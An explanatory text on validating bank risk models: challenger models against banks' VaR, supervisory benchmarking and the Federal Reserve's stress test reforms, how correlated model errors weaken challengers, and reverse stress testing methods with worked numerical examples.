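### Banks' VaR against a simple rival

Federal Reserve researchers Berkowitz and O'Brien tested how much a crude challenger can reveal in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002). They used confidential data from six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' own models covered tens of thousands of positions and several thousand market prices and rates. The challenger used only each bank's total daily trading profit or loss.

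The challenger was a GARCH model, a standard way to forecast how widely a series will vary. In its simplest form,

tomorrow's variance = a + b × (today's surprise)² + c × (today's forecast variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the surprise is the difference between today's result and its forecast, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from past data. Suppose b is 0.1, c is 0.85 and the example desk's standard deviation has been steady at $128,800. If the desk then loses $400,000 in a day, the forecast standard deviation rises to about $176,000 and the VaR jumps overnight from $300,000 to $409,000. Quiet days bring it back down gradually. In a historical simulation over 500 days, by contrast, the same loss would be just one more observation, and the VaR might barely move.

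The six banks' own VaRs had 16 exceptions in total, when about 36 would be expected at 99% coverage. These VaRs were too high on average, in some cases by a factor of two or three, so the banks were holding too much capital against trading losses in ordinary months. Yet 14 of the 16 exceptions occurred between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. At four of the five banks with exceptions in those months, the GARCH VaR rose by between 80% and 250% from its average over the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%.

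Over the whole period the GARCH model had 43 exceptions, close to the expected number, and its average VaR was lower at five of the six banks. The largest losses beyond its VaR were comparable to those under the banks' models, so a bank using it could have held less capital for similar protection. Manganelli (2001) answered "very inaccurate!" to the question in the paper's title in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*.

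The comparison was slightly uneven. The banks left customers' fees out of their VaRs, while the GARCH model included them because it was fitted to reported profits. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its daily results, a rough way to remove the fees, the banks' exception rate rose to about 1%. The fees therefore explain much of the apparent caution at some banks, but almost none at the three most cautious. The adjustment also made the bunching of exceptions in 1998 worse. For the first 165 days, the researchers estimated the GARCH model with data from those same days, which gave it some benefit of hindsight. Formal tests of coverage and clustering rejected about as many GARCH models as bank models. The evidence that the banks' models reacted too slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence that GARCH was better overall.

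GARCH also could not replace the banks' models. If the example desk doubled its holdings this afternoon, its true VaR would double to $600,000, but a model built on past profits would still give $300,000 tomorrow morning. A manager could not use it to decide which position to sell, either.

The financial crisis provided a harder test. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the VaRs of five large US banks with several challengers before and during the crisis, which they dated from June 2007. They estimated each challenger from the previous two years of a bank's trading results. The table shows the share of days on which losses exceeded each 99% VaR, which should be 1%. Bank 5 has no pre-crisis figures because its data began later.

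| Bank | Own VaR, before crisis | GARCH, before crisis | Own VaR, crisis | Historical simulation, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | – | – | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Bank 2 had the worst record, with a rate equivalent to 25 exceptions a year. During the crisis, its GARCH VaR averaged more than four times the bank's own figure. A validator comparing the two would have had good reason to investigate the difference.

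But all of the models understated the risk. Even GARCH had two to three times as many exceptions as it should have, and at bank 5 it did slightly worse than the bank's own VaR. Bank 4's managers would still have been badly surprised by losses if they had switched to the challenger and relied on it.

The historical-simulation challenger was less useful than GARCH because it had much the same problem as the banks' own models, three of which already used historical simulation. The challenger, built from the banks' profits, had exceptions that clustered at all five banks during the crisis, and the banks' own exceptions clustered at most of them. Under the GARCH model, the tests found significant clustering only at bank 4.

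The comparison also exposed faults in GARCH. After a single very large loss, it tended to raise its forecast too far. At banks 3 and 5, the bank's own VaR predicted better than GARCH which days would bring large gains or losses, probably because the bank's model used the bank's current positions. More elaborate versions of GARCH, which allow for extreme losses, helped only moderately at the three better-performing banks. At banks 2 and 4, where the extreme losses occurred, they produced more exceptions than the plain version. One of these versions treated the extreme losses as rare draws from a long-tailed distribution, so it did not raise its estimate of everyday volatility enough.

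O'Brien and Szerszen suggest combining the two kinds of model. A bank or its supervisor could calculate what the current portfolio would have gained or lost on each past day, as historical simulation does, and then fit a GARCH model to those results. The hybrid would reflect both today's positions and recent volatility. It would still not identify the sources of risk within the portfolio, so the researchers propose it as a supplement.

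In a later paper, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the data to the years after the crisis and found that the banks' VaRs had become too conservative again, while the challengers were mostly unbiased. The slow adjustment that was visible in published research in 2001 and costly in 2007 was still present years later. Banks may therefore leave a fault uncorrected even after a challenger has made it obvious.

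### One portfolio, many banks

Supervisors can use each bank's model as a challenger to the others. Banks' reported risk figures are hard to compare because their holdings differ, so supervisors give many banks the same hypothetical portfolio and ask each to calculate its risk. Any differences in the answers must come from the models, the data or the rules in each country.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published two such exercises in 2013. In the first, 16 banks calculated capital requirements for a set of trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the results ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the spread arose because supervisors set different capital multipliers for different banks. Much of the rest came from choices on which reasonable developers could differ, such as how many years of data to use and whether to give recent days more weight.

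In the second exercise, 32 banks estimated the risk of lending to many of the same governments, banks and large companies. The committee calculated that the differences could move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one point. Two banks with identical loans could thus report ratios of 8% and 12%. Both exercises used hypothetical or selected exposures, so the spread across banks' whole balance sheets could be larger or smaller.

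The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the European Union, runs similar exercises every year. It measures the spread by ranking the answers, taking those a quarter and three-quarters of the way up, and dividing their difference by their sum. If those two answers were $250,000 and $350,000, the measure would be 17%. The spread has generally been wider for the more complex measures of trading risk than for plain VaR.

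An unusual result is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a model is faulty. If 15 banks calculate the VaR of the example desk with a correlation of 0.25 and another uses 0.9, the median is $300,000. The lone bank, at $363,000, appears to have the problem, even if it is the only one that has studied how the two markets behave in a crisis. A low result may reflect an honest difference of method or a deliberate attempt to save capital, which a later section discusses, and one cannot tell which from the number alone.

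Acting on the results can also make the next exercise less informative. If supervisors press every outlier to move towards the middle, the spread will shrink whether or not the models improve. European law requires supervisors to correct models that underestimate capital needs without good reason, but the corrections must not lead to standard or preferred methods or cause herd behaviour.

### A challenger held by the supervisor

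In its yearly stress test, the Federal Reserve runs its own models on data about banks' loans and securities. These serve as challenger models that a bank's managers can neither choose nor overrule. Part of a bank's required capital, the stress capital buffer, depends on the results.

For years the Federal Reserve disclosed only part of how the models worked. This made it harder for banks to arrange their balance sheets to suit the models, but it also gave outsiders little chance to find mistakes in models that determined billions of dollars of capital. In 2024, banking groups sued, complaining that the opaque models gave volatile results (Hintze, 2026).

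On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve published two proposals on its stress tests (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). It invited comments on its stress test models and the 2026 scenarios, and proposed to consult the public in future on each year's scenarios and on material changes to the models. The published documentation covered the models' equations, variables and assumptions. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, supported the change but complained that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics feared publication would invite gamesmanship.

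The board then treated its own models as open to challenge. In February 2026 it left banks' existing buffers in place until 2027. Bowman said that waiting for feedback would let the board correct deficiencies in the models before using them to set new requirements (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). The 2026 test used largely the same models as the 2025 test (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). In September, Bowman described two new provisions that had come from the feedback (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, 2026).

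*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one, with yearly consultation on scenarios and models. The Board will also average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a Chinese news report on the decision, explains that the averaging starts in 2028 so that it draws only on models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

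Simple arithmetic gives the same figure for averaging. If a bank's results vary independently from year to year around a constant level, the change in its two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the result from two years ago, because the middle year cancels out. The typical change is therefore half as large as it would be without averaging. However, averaging delays genuine warnings as well as smoothing out the challenger's errors. If a bank becomes riskier and the fall in its CET1 ratio under stress increases from three percentage points to five, the average will show a fall of only four points in the first year.

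Michael Barr, the only governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and, with it, banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, made a more basic objection. He thinks the Federal Reserve should stop using the test to set capital and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. That would reduce the reward for fitting a balance sheet to the published models, but it would also make the test easier for banks to ignore as a challenger, because it would no longer set their capital.

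Both sides of the dispute have a point. Publishing the Federal Reserve's equations lets thousands of outside analysts look for errors in them. But banks can also copy the equations into their own models, and they have a reason to, because the Fed's estimates are used to set their capital requirements. If enough banks do so, their estimates will match the Fed's more often, but the match will be weaker evidence that either is accurate.

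### When both models have the same fault

How much less can be calculated. Suppose a comparison with outcomes or expert knowledge would expose a certain flaw in a bank's estimates, and each of two models has a 20% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

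where p is each model's chance of a miss. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, more than three times as high.

| Correlation of misses | Both models miss the flaw | Challenger catches a flaw that the champion missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a validator, who wants to know about the champion's blind spots. At a correlation of 0.6, the challenger catches fewer than a third of those blind spots, although it is as good a model as before.

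Adding more models of the same kind may barely help. A correlation of 0.6 can arise if all the models miss the same flaws, about 13% of the total, because they share something such as a data set with no recession in it, and each model independently misses 8% of the rest. A third such model would reduce the chance that all of them miss a flaw only from 13.6% to 13.1%. If the models were fully independent, a third would reduce it from 4% to 0.8%.

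A less accurate model can therefore be a better challenger. If the champion misses 20% of flaws and a crude challenger independently misses 35%, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.35, or 7%. That is about half the figure for the more accurate but similar challenger. The VaR studies fit this pattern. GARCH used no information about a bank's positions and could not have been used to run a trading desk, yet it exposed slow adjustment that a second historical simulation largely reproduced.

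The same reasoning applies to machine learning. A neural network can capture patterns that the lending model's formula cannot, such as a steep rise in risk once debt payments take up most of a borrower's income, so comparing the two is a good test of the formula. But if the developers train the network on the same loans to salaried workers in good years, it will have no more information about self-employed borrowers or recessions than the logistic regression has. To find the formula's faults in those cases, the bank needs other data, such as loans from another lender or an earlier downturn. Disagreements may also take longer to explain, because a neural network has no single weight on missed payments that a validator can adjust to see whether the two models then agree.

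A bank cannot easily measure how strongly its models' errors are correlated. Its list of known flaws leaves out those that every model missed, and including them would raise the estimate. Correlated outputs are at best a hint of correlated errors. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the correlations between different banks' VaRs, some of them negative before the crisis, rose to between 0.58 and 0.82 during it. They attribute this mainly to the banks' models all adjusting slowly to the same turmoil. The models shared this error, so a supervisor would have been wrong to take comfort from seeing five banks' estimates move together.

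## How is the scenario that would break a bank found?

Backtests and challenger models help a bank judge its existing estimates, but they do not help it decide which events to worry about. In an ordinary stress test, the scenario writers make that decision. Pritsker (2017) points out in *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction* that a bank that passes has enough capital for the scenarios in the test, but it is unclear how well it would withstand other plausible ones.

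Analysts who run a reverse stress test replace that decision with a search. They first list the risk factors, which are outside conditions that affect the bank, such as house prices, unemployment and exchange rates. Using a model of the bank, they can calculate the loss for any combination of these factors and look for combinations that would ruin it. There are always too many of these to use them all. If a 30% fall in house prices would ruin a bank, so would a 31% fall, as would many combinations of a smaller fall and higher unemployment. The analysts therefore need a measure of plausibility to choose between them.

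### Fixing the plausibility or fixing the loss

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, set a limit on how unusual a scenario may be and search everything within that limit for the largest loss. They wanted to avoid the dangers of picking scenarios by hand. People who rely on history may overlook a harmful event because it has not happened yet, and people who rely on imagination may present managers with an event so far-fetched that nobody knows whether to act on it.

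*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013 working paper, published in *Quantitative Finance* in 2015) fixes a loss and searches for the most likely scenario in which a portfolio loses at least that much. This is a reverse stress test in the strict sense. Engineers who study how structures fail solve the same problem and call the answer the design point.

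Either way, analysts have to compare very different scenarios, such as a crash in house prices and a surge in unemployment. Breuer and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a scenario lies from the average one in standard deviations, adjusted for correlation. For two factors x₁ and x₂, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ between them,

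distance² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the fall in house prices over a year and the rise in unemployment have a correlation of 0.5. If house prices fall by two standard deviations and unemployment rises by two, the distance is 2.3. If both fall by two standard deviations, the distance is 4, even though each factor moves just as far, because this combination goes against their usual relationship. The scenarios within a given distance form an ellipse, stretched in the direction the factors usually move together.

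### A bank that fails at $30 million

Suppose a small bank loses $3 million for each standard deviation that house prices fall in a year and $4 million for each standard deviation that unemployment rises. It has $30 million of capital, so losing that much would ruin it.

In the general solution, x is the list of factor movements, a is the list of losses per unit of movement (3 and 4 here) and ℓ is the ruinous loss. S is the covariance matrix, a table with each factor's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between factors elsewhere. The covariance of two factors is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. Here the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. The loss is a·x, and the squared distance is x′S⁻¹x, where ′ turns a column of numbers into a row.

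Under a normal distribution, scenarios become less likely as their distance grows. The most likely ruinous scenario therefore loses exactly ℓ, because if a scenario loses more, a slightly smaller version of it is more likely and still ruins the bank. Finding the most likely ruinous scenario means minimising x′S⁻¹x subject to a·x = ℓ.

At the minimum, a small step along the line of scenarios that lose ℓ must leave the distance unchanged to a first approximation. That requires S⁻¹x to point in the same direction as a, so x = λSa for some number λ. Putting this into the condition on the loss gives λ × a′Sa = ℓ, and therefore

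x* = ℓSa / (a′Sa), at a distance of ℓ / √(a′Sa).

For the example bank, Sa is (3 + 0.5 × 4, 0.5 × 3 + 4), or (5, 5.5), and a′Sa is 3 × 5 + 4 × 5.5, or 37. The scenario is 30 × (5, 5.5) / 37, or about (4.05, 4.46), which means house prices fall by about four standard deviations and unemployment rises by about four and a half. The correlation brings the two movements closer together. If the factors were uncorrelated, the scenario would be (3.6, 4.8), in proportion to the losses they cause.

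The distance is 30 / √37, or 4.93. Since 37 is also the variance of the bank's loss, the distance is the ruinous loss measured in standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of losing at least that much in a year is about 4 in 10 million.

Other scenarios would cost the bank the same $30 million, as the table shows.

| Fall in house prices | Rise in unemployment | Distance | Likelihood compared with the most likely |
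|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.05 | 4.46 | 4.93 | 1 |
| 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.95 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.11 | 1 in 670 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 8.66 | 1 in 100 billion |

The combined scenario is remote, but it is far more likely than a rise in unemployment large enough to ruin the bank by itself. An analyst who stressed unemployment alone would therefore overestimate how extreme an event it would take to ruin the bank.

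Under the approach of Breuer and colleagues, the worst scenario within a distance k is kSa / √(a′Sa), and the loss is k√(a′Sa). At a distance of 3, the worst scenario is (2.47, 2.71) and the loss is $18.2 million. This scenario lies on the straight line from the average scenario to the ruinous one, (4.05, 4.46), which is reached when k is raised to 4.93. When losses are linear, the two searches move along the same line and differ only in where they stop.

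Managers often want to fix one factor and ask what would follow. Suppose they choose a rise in unemployment of five standard deviations. If the analysts leave house prices unchanged, the loss is $20 million and the distance is 5.77. If they instead set house prices to their expected value given that rise, a fall of 2.5 standard deviations, the loss is $27.5 million and the distance is only 5. Breuer and colleagues prove that setting the other factors to their expected values given the fixed ones always produces the most plausible scenario consistent with the fixed ones. In this example that scenario also has the larger loss, so leaving house prices unchanged would have understated the bank's risk.

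### How much does plausibility depend on the model?

Changing the assumptions about the two factors can alter the probability enormously while barely moving the scenario.

| Assumed behaviour of the factors | Most likely ruinous scenario | Distance | Chance of ruin in a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | (4.05, 4.46) | 4.93 | 4 in 10 million |
| Normal, correlation 0.9 | (4.25, 4.31) | 4.39 | 55 in 10 million |
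| Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | (4.05, 4.46) | 4.93 | 1 in 900 |

Raising the correlation to 0.9 makes ruin more than 13 times as likely. The Student t distribution has a much larger effect. It is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but makes extreme movements more common, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the same variances, it makes ruin about 2,700 times as likely but leaves the scenario unchanged. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, show that this holds generally. Under both distributions, a scenario's likelihood depends only on its Mahalanobis distance and falls as that distance grows, so the closest ruinous scenario is the most likely.

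Fat tails are a realistic assumption for market prices. Glasserman and colleagues fitted Student t distributions to returns on six national share indices and estimated 5.0 degrees of freedom for weekly data and 5.8 for monthly data. A few decades of annual figures on house prices and unemployment could not establish whether the bank's chance of ruin was 1 in 900 or 1 in 2.5 million. The search is therefore better evidence of what could break the bank than of how likely the bank is to fail.

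A large enough error in the model can also change the scenario. At a correlation of −0.5, the scenario would be (2.31, 5.77), mainly an unemployment crisis.

With fat tails, a single scenario also represents the possible failures less well, because they vary more. Among scenarios in which the bank loses exactly $30 million, the fall in house prices has a standard deviation around its most likely value of 0.57 under the normal distribution and 1.69 under the fat-tailed Student t. Losses also tend to be larger with fat tails. Given that the bank loses at least $30 million, its average loss is about $31 million under the normal distribution and $40 million under the Student t.

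Plausibility can depend on how many factors the analysts include. Earlier researchers limited the search to an ellipse containing a fixed share of all scenarios, such as 95%. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who analyse the same bond portfolio this way. One represents each yield curve (interest rates for different maturities) by seven points and has 150 factors in all, while the other uses fifteen points and has 310. The second manager calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as large, because an ellipse in more dimensions has to extend further to contain 95% of scenarios. Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the distance instead of the share of scenarios.

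Hurlin and colleagues also search by distance, but the plausibility score they report depends on the number of factors in the model. The score is the probability of a scenario at least as far from the average in any direction, harmful or not. For the example bank, it is about 5 in a million under the normal distribution. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the bank would raise the score to 0.7%, even though the ruinous scenario, its distance and the chance of ruin would stay the same. Scores for models with different numbers of factors are therefore not comparable.

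McNeil and Smith (2012), in *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, measure a scenario's plausibility by its half-space depth. In a model with two factors, this is the smallest probability that any straight line through the scenario leaves on one side. A scenario counts as plausible if its depth is at least, say, 0.5%. From the plausible scenarios, McNeil and Smith choose the one that would leave an insurer with the lowest net assets and call it the "least solvent likely event". For the example bank under the normal distribution, the set of plausible scenarios is an ellipse at a distance of 2.58. Its worst loss is $15.7 million, which is also the bank's 99.5% VaR. For skewed distributions, the set would not be an ellipse, so it could allow larger movements in the direction where extreme events are more common.

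### Losses that multiply

Losses on loans rarely add up as neatly as in the example. People who lose their jobs may stop paying their mortgages, and the price of their homes then determines how much the bank recovers. Each shock makes the other more expensive. Suppose this interaction adds $1 million × x₁ × x₂ to the loss, which becomes

3x₁ + 4x₂ + x₁x₂.

The bank now fails if both factors move by three standard deviations, because 9 + 12 + 9 = 30. The most likely scenario in which it fails is close to that, at about (2.9, 3.1) and a distance of 3.46. Under the normal distribution, the chance of failure rises from 4 in 10 million to about 1 in 4,000.

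Breuer and colleagues check for such interactions by applying each factor's movement separately and expressing the resulting loss as a share of the total. At (3, 3), the fall in house prices alone accounts for 30% of the loss and the rise in unemployment alone for 40%. The remaining 30% arises only when they happen together. A sum below 100% is the most dangerous case, because tests of one factor at a time will understate the loss. The researchers illustrate this with a test portfolio of loans in euros and Swiss francs. If the franc rises, borrowers who earn euros owe more in their own currency and become more likely to default. A bank that calculates its market risk and credit risk separately and adds the two can miss this effect.

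No simple formula gives the answer for such portfolios, so analysts search for it by computer. Hurlin and colleagues suggest first changing the coordinates so that the ellipses of equal likelihood become circles. The program then searches the boundary of ruin for the point closest to the centre. It may stop at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall, so the researchers run it from many starting points and keep the closest point found.

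Their application examines how wars, sanctions and other geopolitical shocks affect corporate loans. The European Central Bank announced a reverse stress test on such shocks for 2026. Each scenario in their application combines an index of geopolitical risk, such as one based on counts of newspaper articles, with economic factors. The index and these factors change each borrower's probability of default through a logistic formula like the one in the earlier lending model. For example, a shock that added 1.5 to a borrower's score would raise a 2% probability of default to 8.4%. The scenario also changes how much the bank loses after each default.

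The analysts then calculate the bank's CET1 ratio, which falls because loan losses reduce its capital and riskier loans increase its risk-weighted assets. For the earlier bank, with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a $2 billion loss would lower the ratio from 10% to 8%. If risk-weighted assets also rose to $115 billion, the ratio would be just under 7%.

Hurlin and colleagues set out this method without applying it to a real portfolio. They intend the breaking point to match the three-percentage-point fall in the capital ratio used by the European Central Bank, but they define it as 97% of the starting ratio. For a bank starting at 10%, the breaking point would be 9.7%, a fall of only 0.3 points. They also subtract from capital a loss that the bank would rarely exceed even in the chosen scenario. The bank would therefore fail only if its losses were unusually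 large for that scenario, so the plausibility of the scenario alone overstates the danger.

### More than one way to fail

Other scenarios may be almost as likely as the most likely one. In the original linear example, every combination between (3.4, 5.0) and (4.7, 4.0) that costs $30 million is at least half as likely as the most likely one, (4.05, 4.46). A risk committee that prepared only for that point would be treating the result as more precise than it is. These scenarios all combine a housing slump with high unemployment. But a bank that has sold options on the pound might fail if the pound either collapsed or soared, and it would need to prepare differently for each.

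Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect all the scenarios that would break the bank and whose likelihood is within a chosen factor of the most likely one's. They reduce these to a list of typically five to twelve, starting with the most likely and repeatedly adding the scenario that differs most from those already chosen. They also suggest fixing geopolitical risk at several levels and finding, for each, the most plausible economic shock that would break the bank in combination with it. A committee could then see whether a moderate political crisis would break the bank only if combined with an implausibly deep recession.

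A real portfolio can lose money in several distinct ways. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, studied three currency portfolios from a bank, using 3,078 daily observations from August 2008 to June 2020. In a portfolio of five currencies, large losses sometimes came with large rises in the Canadian dollar's exchange rate and sometimes with large falls. When Zhou and Nolde separated the days into two groups, the rank correlation between the portfolio's losses and the Canadian exchange rate was 0.79 in one and −0.61 in the other. The days in the smaller group fell mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and between March and June 2020. A search for the single most likely scenario would have found only one of these patterns, so they estimated a scenario for each group.

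They also needed a more flexible description of how currencies move together. A copula joins the separate distributions of several factors into a joint one. A vine copula builds the joint distribution from pairs of factors, so one pair of currencies can tend to crash together while another does not. In their four-currency portfolio, extreme losses often coincided with extreme moves in the Canadian dollar but showed no such link with the Hong Kong dollar. A normal distribution cannot represent this difference, because under it sufficiently extreme movements in any two imperfectly correlated factors are almost independent. However, a vine copula requires the analysts to choose and estimate a relationship for every pair.

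### Learning from losses that have happened

Glasserman and colleagues try to avoid choosing a full distribution. They take the past periods in which the portfolio lost at least ℓ and average the factor movements in those periods. This average is more extreme than the most likely ruinous scenario, because some of the losses were much larger than ℓ. They therefore multiply it by (ν − 1)/ν, where ν is the degrees of freedom of a Student t distribution fitted to the data. For typical market data, ν is between 5 and 7, which gives a factor of 0.80 to 0.86. The correction is exact only in the limit of very large losses.

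One test of this method used a basket of currencies, half in pounds and the rest split evenly between the Australian dollar, euro, yen and Swiss franc. A loss counted as large if it was among the worst 5% of months from February 2000 to December 2011. In the most likely scenario, the pound falls by 4.4% against the US dollar, the Australian dollar by 5.6%, and the euro and franc by about 4% each. The yen rises by 1%, even though that reduces the loss, because in the data the yen tended to do well in the pound's worst months. Someone inventing a bad month for this basket would probably have made every currency fall.

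That estimate rests on about seven months of data. Glasserman and colleagues calculate a region of uncertainty around each scenario, and they tested the method on simulated data where they knew the true scenario. With five factors and ten large losses, a region that should have contained the true scenario 95% of the time did so in only 25% to 31% of trials. Coverage rose to 84% to 89% with 50 large losses and to about 95% with 500, but few banks have that many to study. For the yen, the region was wide enough that the researchers recommended exploring other scenarios too.

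The same method can be used to check whether a supervisor's scenario is consistent. Glasserman and colleagues examined the first quarter of the Federal Reserve's 2012 stress scenario, which included a 19% fall in US shares and a modest fall in the euro. In past quarters with a similar fall in the euro, the other factors had usually stayed near their normal values, so the euro's fall was not a reason to expect such a crash in shares. A sharp rise in expected share-price volatility fitted the rest of the scenario better. Several of the Federal Reserve's figures were so extreme that no past quarters were comparable, so the researchers had to use milder ones.

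Past losses are hard to use for studying a bank's failure because a bank still in business has never recorded the loss that would end it. Historical simulation with today's portfolio may not produce such a loss either. One remedy is to create new scenarios by taking random weighted averages of past extreme ones and then stretching the results away from their centre. Without the stretching, no new scenario could be more extreme than the worst in the data. A later paper, *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025), extends the Glasserman estimator with statistical methods designed for sparse data on extreme events.

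Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, stretches observed scenarios in a more elaborate way. A main result of large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how very rare events come about, is that such events almost always happen in the least unlikely way. Deo therefore aims to make observed scenarios more severe without changing the typical mixture of shocks behind a large loss. Deo multiplies each shock z by s^κ, where s is the chosen amount of stretching and κ is log(1 + z) divided by the same quantity for the largest shock. If s is 4 and the shocks are 1 and 3, the larger has a κ of 1 and becomes 12, while the smaller has a κ of 0.5 and becomes 2. Under Deo's assumptions about rare shocks, multiplying both by 4 would exaggerate the smaller shock's role in an extreme event.

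Deo tested the method on two simulated systems, a reinsurance market with 30 firms and a network of 30 banks that owe one another money. The aim was to reproduce losses beyond a high threshold from no more than 1,000 observations. At a threshold that the true loss exceeds 0.1% of the time, 1,000 observations contain one such loss on average. In the reinsurance market, the stretched scenarios closely matched a reference sample drawn from a million simulations. A rival method that joined the correct individual distributions with a normal copula produced no losses above that threshold in 100,000 attempts, although about 100 were expected. This is a strong reason to avoid normal copulas, but weaker evidence that the new method would work for a real bank, because Deo generated the data and supplied the exact formula for losses.

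Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, generate whole series of stressed daily returns. They start from a fixed shock to one type of asset, such as a fall in US shares, and fill in the most likely movements of the others. Despite the paper's title, this method is closer to the earlier example of fixing unemployment than to a search that starts from the bank's failure. They tested three versions on market data, one of which assumes a normal distribution, and found that the simulated scenarios made economic sense.

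The method converts the total shock into equal daily shocks. A 30% fall over 60 trading days becomes a fall of about 0.6% a day, and one version averages the other assets' returns on past days when shares fell by about that much. But daily falls of 0.6% are ordinary, and assets may behave differently on such days than in a crash. The method also allows weekly or monthly shocks and correlations estimated only from periods of distress, and those options seem safer for a severe scenario.

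### Failures that spread between banks

Even a bank with sound loans can fail because other banks fail. In *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, Grigat and Caccioli (2017) searched for the smallest outside shocks that would leave each of 44 large European banks with a loss of at least a chosen size. In their model, when a bank loses part of its equity (its shareholders' capital), the loans that other banks have made to it fall in value. Those banks then lose equity too, and the losses spread through the network.

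Suppose that every 1% loss of equity across the network causes a further 0.5% loss in the next round. A lasting outside loss of 5% will then grow towards 10% (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ...). If every 1% loss instead causes a further 1.5%, an outside loss of less than 0.1% can exceed 10% within ten rounds. Using 2015 data on the 44 banks, Grigat and Caccioli also found that as the amplification increased, the shocks needed to cause a given loss became smaller and more concentrated. At an amplification of 1.5, applying the shocks to only the ten most affected banks caused at least half of the total losses. Giving extra capital to the banks that ranked highest in the search made the simulated system more robust.

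The researchers knew how much each bank had lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, but not who had lent to whom. They used an algorithm that spread the loans across all possible pairs of banks, although in real networks many pairs have no loans between them. They also looked for the smallest shock rather than the most likely one, and measured its size by adding up the squared changes in each bank's outside losses. This measure ignores which banks hold similar assets and would therefore suffer together. The results are more convincing about how amplification works than about which European banks were dangerous.

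### Factors and links outside the model

Breuer and colleagues promise that their method will miss no harmful but plausible scenario "in a model of portfolio risk". The promise is limited to the model because the search covers only the factors in it, and the analysts calculate losses only through the links they have included.

Suppose the interaction between house prices and unemployment does add to the example bank's losses, but its developers left it out of the model. The search will return (4.05, 4.46) and a 4 in 10 million chance of ruin, when the true chance is about 1 in 4,000. At (3, 3), where the bank would fail, the model predicts a loss of $21 million, which would leave $9 million of capital. The search therefore discards (3, 3) as survivable, and faster computers, more starting points or a longer list of near-optimal scenarios would not correct the error.

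Omitting a factor has a similar effect. Suppose there is no interaction, but the bank also loses $5 million for each standard deviation by which its own borrowing costs rise, and these costs move independently of the other two factors. The variance of its loss is then 37 + 25, or 62, and the chance of ruin is about 7 in 100,000, roughly 170 times the two-factor model's estimate. In the most likely ruinous scenario, house prices fall by 2.4 standard deviations, unemployment rises by 2.7 and borrowing costs rise by 2.4. A rise of six standard deviations in borrowing costs alone could also ruin the bank, and the two-factor model would show no loss in that scenario.

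Past losses can reveal that a bank's model omits a risk factor. Glasserman and colleagues' method does not require the listed factors to explain the whole loss, so a bank could apply it to its recorded losses even if its model left out borrowing costs. With enough data, the bank would find that a $30 million loss typically comes with movements of about 2.4 in house prices and 2.7 in unemployment. Its two-factor model would give a loss of only $17.9 million for those movements. The bank could tell from the $12 million gap that its model was missing something, but not what. The gap would appear only if the missing factor had already caused large losses.

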